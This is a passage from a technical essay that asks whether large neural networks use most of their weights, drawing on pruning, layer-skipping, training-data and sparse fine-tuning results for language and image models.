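| 6.7B | 10.86 | 969 | 11.55 | 0.06 |
| 30B | 9.56 | 168 | 9.79 | 0.02 |
| 175B | 8.35 | 43,000 | 8.21 | −0.02 |

Magnitude pruning severely damaged the models at every size. In the largest one, it could remove only about 10% of the weights before accuracy suffered, which would suggest that the network uses about 90% of them. SparseGPT could remove 60% with a similar loss of accuracy, which would suggest a figure closer to 40%. The estimate therefore seems to depend on the pruning method.

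SparseGPT differs from magnitude pruning in that it adjusts the remaining weights to make up for each deletion. Suppose a unit has two inputs of equal average size with a correlation of $\rho$, and we delete the first weight, $w_1$. The best adjustment adds $\rho w_1$ to the second weight, and the squared error in the unit's sum falls from $w_1^2$ to

$$w_1^2\,(1-\rho^2)$$

With a correlation of 0.95, the adjustment removes about 90% of the error. With exact copies it removes all of the error, so a doubled network could shrink to half its size. SparseGPT does not use the loss gradient, but like retraining, it can replace weights that were in use. Its results show that weights in larger OPT models are easier to replace, but not that those weights were unused.

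Which weights are removed also matters. Language models have a few inputs that are far larger than the rest, so a weight of 0.01 on an input of 100 contributes more than a weight of 0.1 on an input of 1. Magnitude pruning would remove the 0.01 weight first. The Wanda method multiplies each weight by the typical size of its input before ranking, but doesn't adjust the remaining weights as SparseGPT does. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) reports that with half of LLaMA-2-7B's weights removed, perplexity was 16.0 for magnitude pruning, 6.9 for Wanda and 7.0 for SparseGPT, so a better ranking was enough at this level. With 70% removed, perplexity was 77 for Wanda and 28 for SparseGPT, so adjusting the remaining weights had become important.

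Even the OPT results are compatible with a core that grows almost as fast as the model. If OPT-125M needed all of its weights and OPT-175B only 40%, the growth exponent would be

$$1 + \frac{\ln 0.4}{\ln 1400} \approx 0.87$$

because the larger model has 1,400 times as many parameters. That is close to the exponents for the small image networks. The density would be falling, but the number of weights needed would still have grown 560-fold.

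### Newer language models

Later results do not clearly show how density changes with model size. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) reports on magnitude pruning of half the weights in four Qwen-2.5 models. When the remaining weights were left unchanged, average accuracy fell by 21 percentage points at 7 billion parameters, 9 at 14 billion, 8 at 32 billion and 21 at 72 billion. When the researchers adjusted the remaining weights, the best results were 1.2 to 3.5 points below the original models, and the two largest models lost least. Larger models again had a clearer advantage when the remaining weights could change.

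*COMPACT* (2025) also reports that removing units from inside a model's layers works better as models grow, and describes this as typical of pruning methods. But Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, found that the family mattered too. They pruned ten models in three ways and fitted the remaining performance with

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0\,P_0\,(1-r)^{\alpha}$$

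where $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the original score, $r$ is the share removed, and $P_0$ and $\alpha$ are fitted numbers. Their conclusion describes larger models as more sensitive to pruning, while their discussion of the results describes them as more tolerant. The fitted curves explain how both descriptions could arise. From OPT-1.3B to OPT-30B, $\alpha$ rises from 0.26 to 0.53, which means a steeper decline, but $P_0$ rises from 0.70 to 0.99, which means a smaller initial loss.

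On the curves, OPT-1.3B keeps 66% of its original score with 20% removed, and OPT-30B keeps 88%. With half removed, they keep 58% and 69%. The smaller model overtakes the larger one only when about 72% is removed, and most models have collapsed by then. The larger model therefore tolerates removal better over the useful range.

The newer LLaMA-3.2-3B keeps 46% of its score with 20% of the model removed, compared with 78% for the similarly sized OPT-2.7B. The curve fitted to LLaMA's results matches them poorly, but Sengupta and colleagues also report a sharp early drop in the measurements. They suggest that efficient newer models have less redundant capacity.

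The choice of test affects these percentages. With half removed, the models keep 82% of their reasoning score on the fitted curve but only 27% of their score for answering questions. The reasoning tests are multiple choice, and guessing would give about 35% on average. The models keep about 58% of their advantage over guessing on these tests, so part of the apparent robustness comes from the scoring.

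### Larger image models lose less

The clearest evidence that larger networks use a smaller share of their weights comes from image models. Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution*, pruned a range of ImageNet classifiers to the same levels. With half of the weights removed, DeiT-Tiny lost 4.5 percentage points of accuracy, DeiT-Small 2.6 and DeiT-Base 1.7. Larger models also lost less among the older residual networks, where accuracy fell by 0.64 points for ResNet18, 0.40 for ResNet34 and 0.37 for ResNet50.

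We can estimate densities from the DeiT results by finding the fraction of weights left when accuracy is 5 points below the original. Interpolating between the published levels gives 49% for the tiny model, 42% for the small one and 35% for the base one. Each step up in size doubles the width at the same depth, which roughly quadruples the number of weights. The growth exponent is therefore about 0.9. Density falls slowly, and the core still grows more than tenfold from the tiny model to the base one.

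These accuracies were measured after brief fine-tuning between rounds of pruning, so the exponent describes how small the models could easily become. DeiT-Tiny may also have little capacity to spare on a task as hard as ImageNet. A small model that needs most of its capacity would have a high density even if training had no bias, and density would fall in larger models as they had more capacity to spare. Berlyand and colleagues call the size trend descriptive.

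Simoncini, Varghese and colleagues (2026), in *Your Transformer Is Secretly Elastic*, froze each model's weights and used gradient descent only to learn a ranking of which neurons and attention heads to delete first. In DINOv3 ViT-B/16, an image transformer, they removed enough to save 40% of the computation and still classified 69.4% of images correctly. Accuracy fell below 30% with every other ranking they tested on that model.

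Deleting 427 million parameters from a larger DINOv3 model reduced its accuracy by only 0.8%. The remaining weights had not changed, so the full model already contained the smaller working network.

### Layers that add little

A large model could also leave capacity unused by having more layers than it needs. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l)$$

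Here $h_l$ is the total before layer $l$, and $f_l$ is what the layer computes. Skipping the layer removes $f_l$ from the total, and the model may still work if $f_l$ was small.

Later work gives a fairly negative answer to the question in the title of *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025). *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) compared Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using the similarity between successive totals and the predictions a model would make if it stopped at an earlier layer. Models under-used their depth at every size, after different kinds of training and on tasks of different difficulty. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 26 models trained on proteins, where a subset of layers often contributed most of the useful computation and the rest made small refinements.

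A layer that makes only small refinements is still being used. If each of 30 layers adds an equal share to an answer's score, skipping one lowers the score by only about 3%. Removing many layers does much more damage. On the curve that Sengupta and colleagues fitted to one layer-merging method, removing 20% of the layers left about half of the original score, though results varied widely between models.

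Part of the pattern may come from the way transformers add each layer's output to a running total. If every layer adds an independent vector of length 1, the total after $l$ layers has a length of about $\sqrt{l}$. After four layers, the next layer changes the total by about 50%, but after 64 it changes it by only 12.5%. Later layers would therefore change the total proportionally less even if all of them computed something useful. Rescaling the layers to account for depth, much as μP does for width, could counteract this. Comparing models trained with and without this rescaling would show how much of the unused depth comes from the parameterisation.

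Late layers can also be sensitive to damage. When Frantar and Alistarh pruned two thirds of the layers in two models of about 175 billion parameters, accuracy was highest if they left the last third untouched. In the Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, the right name's advantage peaked only at the final layer, while in the four smaller models it peaked earlier and then declined.

### Does more training data fill a model?

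If a model has limited storage capacity, training it longer on new text should leave less of that capacity unused. The model has more patterns to learn, so each weight is more likely to hold something that the loss depends on. Pruning and quantisation should then do more damage. Quantisation saves memory by rounding every weight to one of a few values, which destroys whatever the weight's finer digits encode.

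*CAST* (2025) gives some direct evidence. Its researchers forced a fixed share of the weights in several models to zero and estimated how much retraining each model needed to recover. Models with more training tokens per parameter needed much more retraining, and the relation was roughly linear. The researchers note that it resembles trends in work on quantisation. They tested only a few models, which had also trained on different data, so another difference between the models could explain the result.

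Comparisons between older and newer models suggest the same conclusion. *OPTIMA* (2025) reports that removing half of LLaMA-3.1-8B's weights with SparseGPT raised its perplexity from 5.84 to 9.30 and lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 64% to 51%. Its loss rose by about 0.47, compared with 0.06 for the older OPT-6.7B. The newer model is much better at predicting text, as we would expect if it uses more of its capacity, but the two families also differ in design and training data.

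Jaiswal and colleagues found what looks like the opposite when they trained five copies of BERT-base on between 60% and 100% of a collection of books. The copies trained on more data ended up with more zero weights and tolerated pruning better. In every copy, the number of zero weights rose abruptly midway through training.

This need not contradict the idea that training on more data uses more of a model's capacity. All five copies trained for 50,000 steps, so those with less data saw the same passages more often, and the amount of data varied by less than a factor of two. More varied text may also have encouraged the models to learn general patterns, which take fewer weights than memorised passages. A storage limit could appear only if training continued on far more new text.

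If capacity does fill in this way, a high density in a well-trained language model is not evidence that gradient training is biased towards using many weights, because any method that kept storing useful information would also produce a high density. The bias can only be detected in models with spare capacity.

### Fine-tuning that changes few weights

After pretraining, developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. This seems to change only a small part of the network. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared ten models before and after such training, across seven algorithms, and found that only 5% to 30% of the parameters had changed. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) gives matching figures, and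 reports that supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, changes about 85% to 95% of the parameters.

Nothing in the training explicitly favoured a sparse update. The changes were spread over nearly all of the weight matrices, and training runs with different random seeds, data and algorithms changed many of the same weights. The updates also had nearly full rank, which is possible even when a matrix has few nonzero entries.

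One possible explanation is rounding. Many models store their weights in bfloat16, a format with about two to three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight has to move by roughly 0.00006 before its stored value changes. If each training step moves it by 0.000001, that takes about 60 steps in the same direction. Near 0.0001, neighbouring values are only 0.0000005 apart, so a single step is enough.

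Rounding would therefore hide changes to large weights but not to small ones. This could explain why different runs seem to change the same weights, since the same weights are small in every run. It could also explain the contrast with supervised fine-tuning, if that uses larger steps. Comparing the changes at higher precision and checking whether the changed weights were mostly small would test this explanation. Another possibility is that reinforcement learning requires only a small change in behaviour, because the model learns from answers it already tends to give.

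In either case, the weights that a sparse update leaves unchanged still take part in every answer, so a sparse update does not mean that the model uses few weights. The result describes how gradient training modifies a network that already works, whereas the hypothesis is about training a network from random weights.

### Active on one input, used across many

A model can use most of its parameters overall and only a few of them for any one token. If each unit in a layer responds to 5% of tokens, independently from token to token, then about 5% of the units are active at a time. Over 100 tokens, however, the share that responds at least once is

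$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%$$

The number of units active on one input is therefore much lower than the number that matter for the whole task. The hypothesis is about the second number.

A mixture-of-experts model divides parts of its layers into separate groups of weights, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. An expert that is unused for one token may be essential for another. Some experts can also receive more tokens overall than others. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) found that pruning DeepSeekMoE-16B worked best without a fixed quota for each layer or expert. The researchers suggest that this let the method keep the heavily used experts and cut more from those that rarely received a token.

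In a short test, rarely active units can look unused. SparseGPT chose which weights to remove from OPT models using 128 passages of 2,048 tokens, or about 262,000 tokens in total. A unit that responds to one token in a million, perhaps for a rare name, has only about a 23% chance of being active anywhere in a sample of that size. A test for idle units has to cover the full range of text the model was trained on, or units that store rare knowledge will look like spare capacity.
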